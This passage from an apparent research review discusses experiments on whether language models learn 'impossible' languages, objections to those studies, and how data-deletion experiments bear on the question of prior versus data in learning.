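The displaced markers hardly affected overall perplexity, but the models predicted the markers less well than in the control language. Interventions on the models' internal activity showed the same mechanism in all three marker languages. Information about the subject's number stayed at the subject until about the third layer and then moved to the position just before the marker. The model trained on the control language developed this mechanism sooner.

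There are several objections to the study:

- Linguists usually claim that human grammar depends on phrases rather than on counting words. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter, whose title objects that the study never makes this comparison. In the control language, the marker always comes immediately after the verb, which a model can learn without recognizing phrases. A fairer control would put it at the end of a phrase of varying length.
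- *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary, because no linguistic measure says how far each one is from being possible.
- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the method to other languages and found no stable boundary. Models often learned the impossible version more easily.

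Other results are mixed. According to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), Yang and others found that models could mostly distinguish a language from its own impossible variants, but some real languages were harder for the models than impossible variants of other languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much higher final training error for reversed text (1.81) than for natural text (0.83), but it used only one run per condition.

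Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, argue that the preference for real languages shrinks as models grow. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was on each altered language than on its English control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
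| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Most of the decline comes from switching to another family of models. Within the Qwen family, the penalty for a fixed shuffle didn't fall between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. The Llama and Qwen models had also trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them, so they could learn an altered language as a disguised form of one they knew. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which languages a large model would learn easily from scratch.

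The two sides disagree partly about what would count as success. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues that learning even some impossible languages easily rules networks out as models of human learners. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by two of Kallini's coauthors, replies that people can learn them too, since volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. It accepts that learners need biases, but not that these must be specific to language or absolute. This reading is reasonable, because the experiments support a general preference for local patterns but give little support to the idea that networks separate possible from impossible languages where linguists do.

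### When the feature does not appear

If the feature is missing from the altered runs, that is evidence that the deleted data is necessary for that model, that text and that amount of training. It doesn't establish that the data is necessary in general, because the experiment tests only one of the possible training sets without it. A single convincing case of the feature appearing without the data would refute the general claim.

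Suppose a network needs either 500 direct examples of a construction or 5,000 related ones to form a feature for it. A corpus of 100 million words has 1,000 direct examples and 2,000 related ones. Deleting the direct examples will prevent the feature from forming, so they will look necessary. A corpus ten times as large has 20,000 related examples, so the same deletion will have no lasting effect.

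A feature may also be missing because the model is too small or was checked too early in training. Some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated string, and when Chen and colleagues deleted the most useful sequences, they only delayed induction heads. Before calling data necessary, researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with more filtered text, a larger model and a longer schedule. They should also check that the reference runs form the feature reliably, since otherwise its absence from the altered runs doesn't show that the data was necessary.

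The shape of the learning curve can also help show whether a model had too little data. In a follow-up to their experiments with invented words, Oba and colleagues made the added sentences more complicated, for instance by putting distracting words between the invented word and the cue to its gender. Accuracy eventually stopped improving as they added examples. A plateau like this suggests that more sentences of the same kind wouldn't have helped, while a curve still rising at the largest number of examples suggests too little data. But they added at most 100 sentences, so accuracy might improve again with more.

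### Is "prior or data" the right question?

In statistics, a **prior** is what a learner favours before it has any evidence. For an idealized learner choosing between two rules,

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the data under rule A / probability of the data under rule B)

Suppose a learner's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against rule A and in favour of rule B, and each relevant sentence is twice as probable under A as under B. Ten such sentences make the odds about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. If a filter removes all twenty, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the choice depends only on the prior. The learner is the same in each case, so we can't say whether its choice comes from the prior or the data without specifying which data.

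The same dependence appears in the results of Patil and colleagues, although real networks don't calculate these odds. On pairs like "A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear", Transformers beat LSTMs by 0.8 points after training on the full text and by 16.1 points after training on the filtered text, so the architecture made almost no difference until the direct evidence was removed. Transformers don't have the better prior for all grammar, since on "Only / Even Bill would ever complain" they did worse than LSTMs by 6.0 points before filtering and by 28.4 points after it.

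Even the bias can depend on data. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) found that starting with simpler sentences substantially changed which artificial languages models seemed to prefer. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a bias by training them on artificial structures before natural language. Although that bias came from training, it acts as a prior for everything the models learn afterwards.

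We can still ask what a bias contributes when the data is fixed, or what some data contributes to a given learner. But it is more useful to ask how much evidence, and what kind, a particular learner needs than to ask whether a feature comes from the prior or the data. The circle of months depended on both the evidence from seasonal words and the embedding's small number of dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the neutral values exactly, and the months would no longer form a circle. With fewer dimensions, the embedding has to rely on patterns that many words share, and those patterns include the yearly cycle.
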